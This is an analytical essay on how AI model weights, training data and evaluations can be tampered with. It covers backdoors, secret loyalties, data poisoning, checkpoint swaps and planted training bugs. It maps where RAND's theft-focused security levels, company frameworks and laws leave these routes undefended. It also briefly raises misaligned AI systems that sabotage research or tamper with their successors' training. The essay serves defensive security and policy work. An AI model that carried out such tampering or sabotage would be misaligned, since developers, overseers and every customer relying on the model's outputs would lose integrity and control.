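# Tampering with AI Model Weights and Training: The Integrity Gap in Theft-Focused Security Levels

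## Confidentiality, integrity and the making of a frontier model

An AI language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. They are expensive to produce for a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The finished weights are files on a disk, and an attacker who reaches them can copy or change them.

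A thief has to get the copied weights out of the developer's systems. RAND points out that frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. The developer can monitor outgoing traffic, limit the rate at which data leaves the servers, and keep few copies. If the theft succeeds, the developer's own model works as before, and the danger comes from what the thief does with the copy.

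An intruder who changes the weights needs to send out little or no data, so a cap on outgoing traffic may never affect them. The developer keeps the altered model, tests it and sells access to it. Some defences, such as locked doors and strong logins, keep out both thieves and tamperers. But an attacker can also change a model without touching the weights file, by altering the data or code that produces it. Banerjee, a researcher on AI security, therefore argues that a developer who has prevented every theft must still ask whether anyone has tampered with the model or its training data.

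### The three security goals

Information security has long distinguished confidentiality, which theft violates, from integrity, which tampering violates. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability as ensuring timely and reliable access to it. Its definition of integrity includes authenticity (a file comes from its supposed source) and non-repudiation (a person who approved a change cannot later deny it).

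The standard grades the possible damage separately for each goal, as low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. The same information can get different grades for different goals. For example, a public flood warning needs no secrecy, but a false water level in it could get people killed.

In *AI Integrity*, the policy researchers Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply the three goals to AI. Confidentiality means preventing the theft of weights and training data and keeping proprietary algorithms secret. Integrity means keeping models, training data and the infrastructure for training and running models free from tampering. Availability means keeping the service running, for instance when an attacker tries to knock a data centre offline. A model can need integrity without confidentiality. Anyone may download an open-weight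 model, so its weights aren't secret, but users still need to know that their copy is the one the developer released.

Integrity covers more for an AI model than for ordinary software. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, which a reviewer can compare with an approved version. A model learns its behaviour from data, so its integrity depends on everything that went into training as well as on the final file.

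### From web text to a deployed model

Training begins with text, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) draws on a 240-trillion-token pool of Common Crawl text from before 2023. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a mid-sized language model, lists 20.7 trillion training tokens from web crawls, code repositories, PDF documents and synthetic text generated by other models.

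Almost anyone can write to the raw material at this stage, because anyone can publish a web page or a public code repository. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and NIST (2025) notes that a person who buys one of the listed domains can replace what later downloaders receive. Once the text is in the developer's storage, normally only data engineers and storage administrators can edit it.

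Filtering comes next. The JoyAI team cleaned its web pages with fixed rules, removed near-duplicates, screened out prohibited material and took out text that overlapped with the tests it planned to use. It also trained two models from the existing Qwen family to judge text quality, one of which strips leftover advertisements and navigation bars. A filter can therefore be a model, with weights and training data that someone could alter. Someone could also alter the filtering rules, the thresholds for rejecting a document and the proportion of each source in the final mixture. The data team normally controls all of these. By loosening a rule, an attacker lets through text that the developer meant to exclude, without having to add any.

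In pre-training, the model takes in this text batch by batch and predicts each next token. The training program measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss), works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it. In its simplest form the update is

w′ = w − ηg

where w is the weight before the step, w′ the weight after it, g the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the nudge. Each term has a source that someone could tamper with. The slope g depends on the batch of data and on the code that calculates the loss, while η comes from a configuration file. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives the figures for a small research run: 100,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or roughly 210 billion tokens, on 64 graphics processors. Pre-training engineers and the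 administrators of the computing cluster can normally change the code and configuration. Outside suppliers have some influence too, because training code relies on software libraries that they write.

The training program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given point in the run. They let a run resume after a crash and serve as starting points for later stages. In *Closing the Loop*, training continued from the step-100,000 checkpoint for another 47,684 steps on about 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Whatever is in a checkpoint carries over into the next stage. The training job usually writes checkpoints automatically, so anyone who holds the job's credentials or administers the storage can overwrite one.

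A model fresh from pre-training can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training changes that, often in two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on another family of language models, describes fine-tuning on a mixture of proprietary, licensed and open-source examples, including the preferred answers from preference pairs, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked.

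Developers can also use such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. The reward model shapes the main model's behaviour on many prompts that no human checks, though customers never see the reward model and its weights are stored in a different file.

An attacker could tamper with post-training by altering the example answers, the preference marks, the instructions given to the people who produce them, or the reward model itself. Banerjee and Aarne observe that most of this data comes from private sources, so altering it takes inside access. However, many people may have that access. As NIST notes, developers may deliberately gather post-training data from a large number of people, and some buy it from specialist vendors. Users can also have a small, indirect influence on the data.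 Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists feedback sent through thumbs buttons among the user data the company may collect for training.

Before release, staff evaluate the model's ability and safety. Someone tampering at this stage could alter the test questions, reference answers, grading programs, pass marks or recorded results. The evaluation team can normally edit these, and outside testers write their own reports. The test questions are also used much earlier, when developers remove matching text from the training data. A model that has already seen a test will score too well on it, so the LFM2 team searched for exact overlaps and then for paraphrases. Altering an evaluation doesn't change the weights, but it may change which weights the developer releases.

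Deployment puts more copies of the approved weights into use, on the servers that answer users. The weights run there with serving software and a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes the user's text. RAND lists five environments in which models need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and premises where a separate organisation runs the model. Deployment engineers and server administrators can normally write to the weight files, as can the other organisation's administrators when the model runs on its premises. Banerjee and Aarne call it a swap attack when someone replaces approved weights with altered ones, and they raise the same concern about the system prompt.

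### Hashes, signatures and provenance

Checking whether one of these files has changed requires something to compare it with, such as a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing a single bit in a terabyte of weights alters the fingerprint just as thoroughly. NIST describes how the publisher of a web dataset can also publish hashes, so that a downloader who gets a different hash knows the content has changed since.

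Comparing hashes won't reveal tampering if an intruder can replace both the checkpoint and the record of its hash, because the two will still match. Digital signatures address this with a pair of linked keys. An engineer who approves a checkpoint signs its hash with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, but an intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid one for a different file. In May 2025, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, announced guidance that recommends such signatures for trusted revisions of AI training data.

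Neither tool shows whether the file was sound when the engineer signed it, so a dataset that was already poisoned will pass every later check. Provenance is a verifiable record of what went into a model, who handled it and what they did. For a web page in a training set, the record might include its address, download date, text hash and the version of each filter it passed through. Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, an account of the same guidance, describes a provenance database that is signed cryptographically so that an intruder cannot alter the record along with the file unnoticed.

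### Subversion and sabotage

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks on integrity by their purpose. Model subversion makes a model serve the attacker. Model sabotage makes it worse.

The simplest kind of subversion is a broad bias, such as a slant towards one government in every answer about politics. Because the bias is broad, an evaluator can look for it by asking many political questions.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In a 2017 example cited by NIST, researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to link the patch with the false label, so it misclassified any picture containing the patch. In a language model, the trigger might be a rare phrase and the hidden behaviour a flaw in the code it writes. Tests that never include the phrase will not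 reveal the flaw.

A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to advance one actor's interests, hidden from the developer and other legitimate parties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) distinguishes it from the standard backdoor, which ties a fixed trigger to a fixed response. A secretly loyal model could act under varied conditions and in ways the attacker never specified. For example, a model loyal to a company might bias its advice on a merger and also overlook a fault in the company's software.

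Sabotage does not require such allegiance, since the attacker may just want a rival's model to reason less well or use more computing power for each answer. The attacker can also disrupt the model's development, for example by planting a bug that slows a training run.

NIST instead classes poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance as an attack on availability, because it makes the model unusable, and reserves integrity for targeted changes and backdoors. NIST labels an attack by its effect, while Banerjee and Aarne label it by the unauthorised change that caused the effect. Their approach is more useful to a defender deciding which files and permissions to protect, because the same write access can be used for either kind of attack.

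### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report on weight theft pairs five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), with five security levels (SL1 to SL5). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. OC1 is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, and OC2 is a capable individual with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 is either an insider or ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. OC4 is 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state resources, and OC5 is 1,000 experts with years, up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a leading state. A system at a given security level can probably thwart all or most operations by the attacker class with the same number, though for SL5 RAND asks only that this claim be plausible.

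## What theft-focused security levels protect and what they leave out

RAND looked "exclusively" at theft, copying and mimicry of a frontier model's weights when it set its five security levels. (Mimicry means training a second model on the first one's answers until the two behave alike.) RAND lists integrity and availability among the other important parts of AI security, but places both outside its scope and ends by calling for more work on them. Critics of the levels don't dispute this, but they object that nobody has set comparable levels for tampering.

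The focus on theft also determined which defences went into the levels. The researchers listed 38 types of attack and, with the help of outside experts, scored how likely each was to succeed, from 1 to 5, for every class of attacker. Success meant bringing the attacker closer to stealing the weights. Defences against an attack generally went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Bribing an employee, for example, scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 (at most a 20 per cent chance of success) and 4 for OC3 (60 to 80 per cent), so defences against disloyal staff begin at SL3. RAND left data poisoning off the list because a weight thief would be less likely to use it, so this procedure gave no reason to add a defence against it at any level.

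RAND's list of 38 attacks includes tampering where it could help a thief. In one attack, the attacker deliberately compromises the machine-learning supply chain (hardware, data annotations, software or the model itself) to run malicious code on the developer's systems. RAND also mentions an attacker who manipulates a model that screens network traffic, as one step in a theft. Attackers whose end goal is the altered model are out of scope.

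### The two reasons for the narrow scope

RAND gives two reasons for concentrating on weights, the first of which is risk. Weights combine the data, algorithmic improvements and computing that went into a model. For GPT-4, the computing alone would have taken a single graphics processor thousands of years. An attacker who steals the weights doesn't have to assemble any of this. They need only the architecture (the structure of the network that the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

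The first reason explains why weights are a better target than the architecture or the training data, but not whether stealing them is worse than altering them. A tamperer doesn't even need the computing power to run the model, since the developer runs the altered version and customers bring it their work. But tampering is harder in other ways. A thief can use the model immediately and remove its safety training, while a tamperer has to devise a change that has the intended effect and gets past the developer's tests, then wait for someone to rely on the model.

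The answer may also change over time. In *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights, SL5 Task Force co-lead Thiergart argued that security would still matter because of sabotage, even if Chinese developers caught up with American ones. A rival with equally good models has less to gain from stealing. But once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, even a short setback might make a developer lose its lead permanently, and nobody knows whether recovery would take days, weeks or months. Thiergart described tampering with models and training data as a threat that had only recently entered the discussion.

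RAND's second reason is that weights are more feasible to protect than architectures or training data. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many engineers need to know it. Much of the training data comes from outside, so the developer doesn't fully control it. Weights are very large, and few people need to read all of them, so a developer can let staff use the weights without letting them take a copy.

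The order of difficulty is different for integrity. An engineer can leak an architecture by memorising it, but that doesn't change the architecture. Finished weights are arguably easier to protect from alteration than from copying, because servers have to read them constantly to answer users, but nothing needs to write to an approved file, and comparing hashes would reveal any change. Weights in the middle of a training run are harder to check because every step changes them. Training data is harder still, for the reason RAND gives. The feasibility argument is therefore a fair reason to set training data aside, but it doesn't apply to finished weights.

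The focus on theft also affects which models are considered worth protecting. RAND excludes models whose weights a developer doesn't consider critical to secure, and says that once a model is public "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". That is true for theft, but users of open-weight models still need unaltered copies. A small model that filters training text may also be worth little to a thief, but its weights affect what a frontier model learns.

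### The benchmarks, measure by measure

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark system, which is a list of the measures it estimates are the minimum for that level. Each list includes everything from the levels below. RAND offers the benchmarks as a guide for security teams, not as a complete standard or a test of compliance.

Many of the measures in theft-focused security levels, such as strong passwords, prompt software updates and guarded buildings, keep out intruders of every kind. The table below sorts the main remaining measures by whether they would also hinder someone trying to change a model.

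| Level | Measures that also hinder tampering | Measures that hinder only copying |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access limited by role; logs of who opened the weights; a check on the reputation of important software | Encryption of stored weights |
| SL2 | Hardware security keys for logging in; logs that nobody can edit; security reviews of suppliers | Stronger encryption of stored weights; shredding of printed documents |
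| SL3 | Two people's approval for changes to sensitive code; security review before sensitive actions; background checks; comparison of security software with an approved copy | Interfaces that resist copying; limits on output and on queries per login |
| SL4 | A 24-hour wait before changes to the weights interface take effect; a list of permitted applications; protected hardware that runs only audited, signed code | Hardware caps on outgoing data; random noise in outputs; drills in which staff try to smuggle weights out |
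| SL5 | A ban on working with the system alone; software and hardware only from exceptionally reliable sources; formal verification of critical hardware | A 50-gigabyte monthly limit on data leaving the isolated network; response times that reveal nothing about the weights |

The measures in the middle column vary in how much they help. At SL3, at least two people must approve updates to sensitive code. RAND's definition of a sensitive interaction includes code that can access the weights, so a developer could reasonably apply the rule to training code. It may not cover a script that filters web pages, because the script never touches the weights. An intruder who controls several employees' accounts could propose a change with one and approve it with another overnight, but the 24-hour wait at SL4 gives real employees time to notice.

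Comparing software with an approved copy comes closest to an integrity measure. The security team keeps a read-only, hashed "gold image" of all the software that protects the weights, and frequently compares it with the software in use. A mismatch may indicate a break-in. RAND notes that developers could expand this method to protect the integrity of the whole system, but says this isn't the focus of its report. The benchmark doesn't require the same comparison for the weights.

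SL4 also requires software to meet the third level of SLSA, a scheme for recording how software was built. RAND warns that SLSA doesn't rule out tampering with the source code or malicious code from the supplier. SLSA also doesn't cover the other software a program depends on, so the developer has to check that separately.

The right-hand column also needs qualification. Encryption prevents an outsider who reaches the disk from making a precise change to the weights, though not from scrambling them. It does nothing against someone who works through the system that holds the keys, because that system will encrypt an altered file like any other. A copy-resistant interface that permits only questions and answers also prevents editing, but researchers need to do more than ask questions, and RAND allows for that.

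In one of RAND's SL3 designs, authorised users can upload code and data to the server that holds the weights and run whatever they like there. The results come back through a separate channel limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. That is 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model, so stealing the weights this way would take centuries. RAND sets no similar limit on uploads, although staff monitor a sample of traffic in both directions. A researcher could upload a few files of training examples and change the model's behaviour without coming near the output limit. If the altered copy then replaced the approved one, the tampering would have succeeded even though the theft defences worked as intended.

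Several routes from data to deployment have no dedicated defence even at SL5:

| Route | Nearest measure in the benchmarks | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages or public code | Reviews of software and suppliers | No check on the content of training data |
| Loosened filters or an altered data mixture | Two-person approval for sensitive code | The rule may not cover code that never touches the weights |
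| Altered example answers or preference marks | Vetting of staff and suppliers | No check on what vetted people do to the data |
| An altered reward model | The protections for weights | They apply only if the developer considers the reward model critical |
| Altered safety evaluations | Access controls on sensitive assets | No comparison of tests or results with an approved version |
| A swapped checkpoint | Access controls and logs | No hash or signature for the weights themselves |
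| A planted bug that slows training | Two-person approval for sensitive code | No check on whether the run performs as it should |

The first row is the hardest to reconcile with a scale based on attackers' resources. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher who, acting alone, placed text in public code repositories that ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data and let users bypass the model's safeguards. RAND's scheme would put a lone individual in OC1 or OC2, yet even SL5 includes no measure that would have involved checking that text.

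### The case for an integrity framework

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compare progress on the three security goals. Availability gets plenty of attention because outages immediately cost companies revenue. RAND's report describes the threats to confidentiality and the defences against them, though developers have yet to implement much of it. Banerjee and Aarne write that there is no equivalent framework for integrity that maps the threats, defines security levels or gives concrete guidance.

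Banerjee and Aarne's claim is a little too strong with regard to threats and guidance. NIST has published a detailed classification of attacks on machine learning, and the NSA's guidance covers the protection of training data. However, neither specifies how much protection is enough against a particular attacker, as RAND's levels do for theft, and Banerjee and Aarne are right about this gap.

RAND's classes of attacker would be awkward to reuse for threats to integrity. RAND puts criminal gangs and disloyal employees together in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely to attack a model's integrity, since insiders can reach private training data and know how it is filtered. But they leave criminal gangs off their list of main threats, because ransomware or stolen weights would bring in more money for less effort.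 They rank states first. They also include AI systems with goals of their own, which might tamper with the training of their successors and which RAND's five classes don't cover.

Executives such as the chief executive or chief technology officer are a particular concern because they can often override security controls and give a plausible business reason for unusual access. They may also have influence over the people who would investigate them. RAND's measures against insiders cover senior staff too, but they depend on someone above the suspect wanting the rules enforced.

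Banerjee and Aarne propose four layers of defence: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring the model in use because the other three may have failed. They consider all four seriously underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives will be enough to fix this. Among other steps, they want NIST to write voluntary AI security frameworks and the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models.

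Nevo, who was first author on RAND's 2024 report, has since made a similar point about incentives in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The example is a foreign state that plants backdoors for use in a future war. The backdoors don't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to look for them. Nevo proposes a government programme of two to three years to develop the tools for SL5, and widens the goal from preventing theft to preventing "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage".

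Some of the proposals follow from that wider goal. Nevo wants the interfaces to model weights to prevent any single person from copying or changing the weights. Intelligence agencies would report on plans to modify or sabotage AI systems. The Department of Commerce would trace the supply chains of AI hardware and software, including the points in shipping and handling where someone could tamper with a component. US agencies would also attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using their own most advanced methods.

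But none of the proposals deals with training data. Nevo also reprints RAND's list of attacks, which still leaves out data poisoning. The plan would protect a developer much better against someone breaking in to alter a model, but would add little protection against someone publishing a poisoned web page that the developer later collects as training data.

### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a version 0.1 draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. The draft adds requirements to an existing NIST catalogue of security controls, and covers only controls that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

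It names confidentiality, integrity and availability as its goals. The assets it protects include the most capable models, the software and research behind them, and the inputs an attacker could use to poison or backdoor a model. It therefore includes training data in SL5, although RAND had left it out.

All data from outside, including training data, evaluation data, code, configuration files and images, must first go to a staging area physically separate from the developer's internal systems. Automated detectors then screen it for poisoning and other content intended to compromise an AI system. Data that passes can move on, and anything suspicious stays in quarantine until the developer decides what to do with it. The developer also records which detector version screened which data, so that it can repeat the screening when detectors improve.

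People review only the text that detectors flag or can't process, and they may review only a sample if there is too much of it. Poisoned text that the detectors miss can therefore enter the training data unread. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that the best current methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Their draft requires developers to invest in detection research, and they say breakthroughs are necessary to deal with the threat fully.

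Its controls on people and code are more mature. Sensitive operations on protected models require two authorised people, at least one of whom must hold SenL-5, the highest of five personnel sensitivity levels modelled on government security clearances. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a detailed background form, and at the top two levels investigators also interview the candidate and their references. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

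Two-person approval stops a single disloyal custodian from replacing the weights. It may not protect the training data, because the developer decides which operations need approval. A person's sensitivity level depends on their access to protected models and critical infrastructure, so someone who edits preference data but never handles the weights might receive a low level unless the developer counts the data systems as critical infrastructure.

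The weights stay in isolated "weight enclaves", where processors run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Staff can't write and run code there interactively. The processors must also support attestation. When a processor starts up, it measures its firmware (built-in software) and signs the result with a key stored in the hardware. Another machine can check this signature before sending any data, without trusting the server that houses the processor.

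These controls make it much harder to run unauthorised code on the weights, but they can't verify that an authorised training program received sound data. The draft specifies signatures for code and firmware but not for weights or datasets. To replace a checkpoint, an intruder would have to defeat the isolation and the two-person rule, but the draft doesn't separately require a comparison of the file with a signed original. Later versions may fill this gap, since Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security government standards.

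The draft lists other open problems. Processors that meet the requirements may not be available in time. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protections depend on a separate processor in the server, and the manufacturer's security claims do not cover physical attacks. Nobody has shown that checks on the sequence of operations can work for something as complex as training. Private companies may not be able to vet staff well enough to exclude a foreign state's agents without government help. The draft also mentions misaligned AI systems that sabotage research, but leaves specific defences against them to later versions.

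Even at SL5, some protection against sabotage is optional. The draft bases its building requirements on US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Which of those rules apply depends on whether the developer is worried mainly about theft or also about sabotage. The developer's own security chief certifies the building, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether self-certification means much.

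The draft sets no integrity requirements for SL1 to SL4. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with a few perhaps adopting parts of SL4. For these companies, the draft describes a distant goal but does not indicate which integrity measures to adopt first. Companies could adopt some of the measures before SL5. For example, staging areas for outside data and two-person approval for changes to the weights do not require new chips or windowless buildings.

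RAND has since published a second set of levels, also for confidentiality. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) to protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. They match five levels of protection to the same five classes of attacker and identify 44 types of attack. In their summary, they describe the harm as unauthorised disclosure, which could make a developer lose its technological lead or help others build dangerous systems. The summary doesn't mention integrity.

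Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. ISL3 introduces formal classification and separate network segments, and the top two levels may require isolated facilities and travel restrictions. Compartmentalisation could protect integrity by limiting how many people know enough about a training method to sabotage it precisely, but it could also harm integrity by leaving fewer colleagues able to notice sabotage.

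## What company frameworks and laws say about altered weights

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will add if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares twelve of these frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Eleven include measures to secure model weights, which METR says are meant to prevent theft by increasingly sophisticated adversaries.

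The frameworks emphasize theft because nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A model that crosses a threshold is dangerous if misused, so the developer has to stop outsiders from copying it. These thresholds address tampering less well. A modest coding model might cross none of them, but an attacker could still train it to put security flaws into its customers' software.

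The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI followed this pattern at the time. Google DeepMind tied its recommended security levels to the risk of exfiltration, meaning that someone copies the weights out of the company's systems. In its framework, xAI aimed to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Meta called for protecting its most dangerous models against "hacking or exfiltration". Hacking could include altering a model, but the word alone doesn't commit Meta to checking for alterations.

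### Anthropic's recommendations and plans

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, deals with altered models mainly in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic keeps these recommendations separate from its own plans and says it can't commit to following them unilaterally, because if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

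The recommendations get broader as models become more capable. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic asks developers to guard against misuse of their products and "theft of model weights". The recommendations first cover altered weights for a model that could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind. Developers should then make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause a catastrophe using "stolen or modified model weights".

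The most demanding recommendations apply once AI can automate the work of top research teams. The developer should then have a strong argument that even insiders with the most access couldn't do catastrophic harm, including by making unauthorised changes to a model. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. The developer should also show that training hasn't given the model dangerous goals, deliberately or accidentally, or that the model is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

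Anthropic estimates that protecting model weights against theft and modification would require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. However, SL4 is a poor measure of protection against modification, because RAND designed it to prevent theft.

Anthropic promises to protect its own models at least as strongly as its existing ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard requires. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company narrowed the security part of this standard in May 2025, so it no longer covers sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Its reasons concerned theft: few employees might be capable of stealing a model, and weapon-makers were more likely to get around its safeguards with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats them). Neither reason applies to an employee who alters a model, because one such person could affect every customer.

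Anthropic's newer goals address tampering more directly. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models". By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work. AI would search these records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, partly to make sure that no employee, outside attacker or AI model has manipulated training. By July 2027, Anthropic also aims to harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise the weights or the training process. It grades itself on these public targets but doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

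Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a specific set of weights. *Previous goals* (2026), the company's archive of completed and retired targets, explains that the check is meant for very sophisticated attackers who might modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve them. While developing the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. Such a check could expose a swap attack on the servers but not poisoning during training, because the poisoned weights would be the approved ones.

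Anthropic also no longer routinely runs one check on its training data. The check looked for serious conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave, in a representative sample of post-training data and rewards. It found nothing that existing processes weren't already catching, and a recent repeat flagged nothing. This is some evidence against widespread problems, but weak evidence against targeted poisoning. If an attacker had poisoned one example in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no poisoned examples about 90% of the time. A poisoned example also might not visibly conflict with the constitution.

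### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). In it, the company sets a goal of maintaining the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of its critical assets, which include training data as well as weights.

The measures OpenAI lists are less specific about integrity. OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, approval by several people and detailed logs. It guards against insiders by screening and training staff, watching for unusual activity, and running models in closed environments with restricted outgoing connections. Approval by several people would hinder tampering if it covers changing the weights as well as reading them. But OpenAI doesn't mention checking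 for poisoned data or comparing the weights with an approved copy. The list isn't exhaustive, so outsiders can't tell whether the company does either.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main safety document, dates from April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it in August 2026. OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming Astra system might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An intruder with enough access to such a platform could alter files that other developers download, so the incident matters for integrity as well as secrecy.

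### State laws in California and New York

Company frameworks began as voluntary documents. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes them as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the EU.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", so the requirement covers alteration as well as theft.

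This duty is binding, and the state can penalise developers for breaking the framework they wrote. But developers choose their own security practices, and the law sets no minimum comparable to a security level. The clause also covers only weights, not training data.

SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include unauthorised modification of weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a backdoor before it hurt anyone would not have to report it under that heading. Other companies might then never learn about an attack they could also be facing.

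New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, called for protections against "unauthorized access to, or misuse of" frontier models. This wording covers tampering only indirectly, through the access a tamperer needs. Governor Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

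Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have measures, where appropriate, against attacks that manipulate the training data ("data poisoning") or pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models, and does not explicitly mention poisoning. It requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

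Both articles are binding, but their duties don't match what each company can inspect. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model has an explicit duty concerning poisoning, yet it usually can't inspect that model's training data. The model's developer can inspect the data but has only the general duty in Article 55. Regulators could reasonably read "adequate" in that article to include protection against poisoning, but the article doesn't explicitly require it.

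A code of practice describes how developers can comply with Article 55. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, though the article still applies to any of Meta's models that qualify. Under the code, developers encrypt unreleased weights, limit unmonitored internal access to them and guard against insider threats.

The code exempts a model from these security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could get the better model for free, but less sense for tampering, because a bank that uses the weaker model still relies on its answers.

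### Advice from government agencies

Government guidance covers training data in more detail, but it is voluntary. Guidance the NSA announced in May 2025, written with agencies including those of the UK, Australia and New Zealand, lists the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as two of three main risks. (The third is drift, when the data a system meets in use gradually stops resembling its training data.) The signatures and provenance records it recommends help mainly against changes made after the data is collected.

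In August 2025, NIST proposed five "control overlays" for AI. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular use. Four were for organisations that use or adapt AI systems, and one was for AI developers. Overlays could turn broad advice about integrity into specific controls that an auditor can check, but private companies would still be free to ignore them.

### Four recommendations from IAPS

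In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne argue that the US government should do more because companies lack the specialised expertise to defend against foreign intelligence services and face pressure to develop models quickly. They make four recommendations.

The first is a programme of test attacks. Few people are expert in both breaking into networks and corrupting a model's training, so Banerjee and Aarne would divide the work. Intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data and computing clusters, while private firms would get access to a copy of the training system and try to subvert or sabotage a model there. Using a copy avoids ruining an expensive training run but makes the tests less realistic. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies, and by its third year it could be mandatory for developers with large federal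 contracts. Banerjee and Aarne admit they don't know how to test poisoning of pre-training data, since later training might remove its effects.

Their template is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team simulated attacks on US military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The team's success exposed weak defences and contributed to the eventual creation of US Cyber Command.

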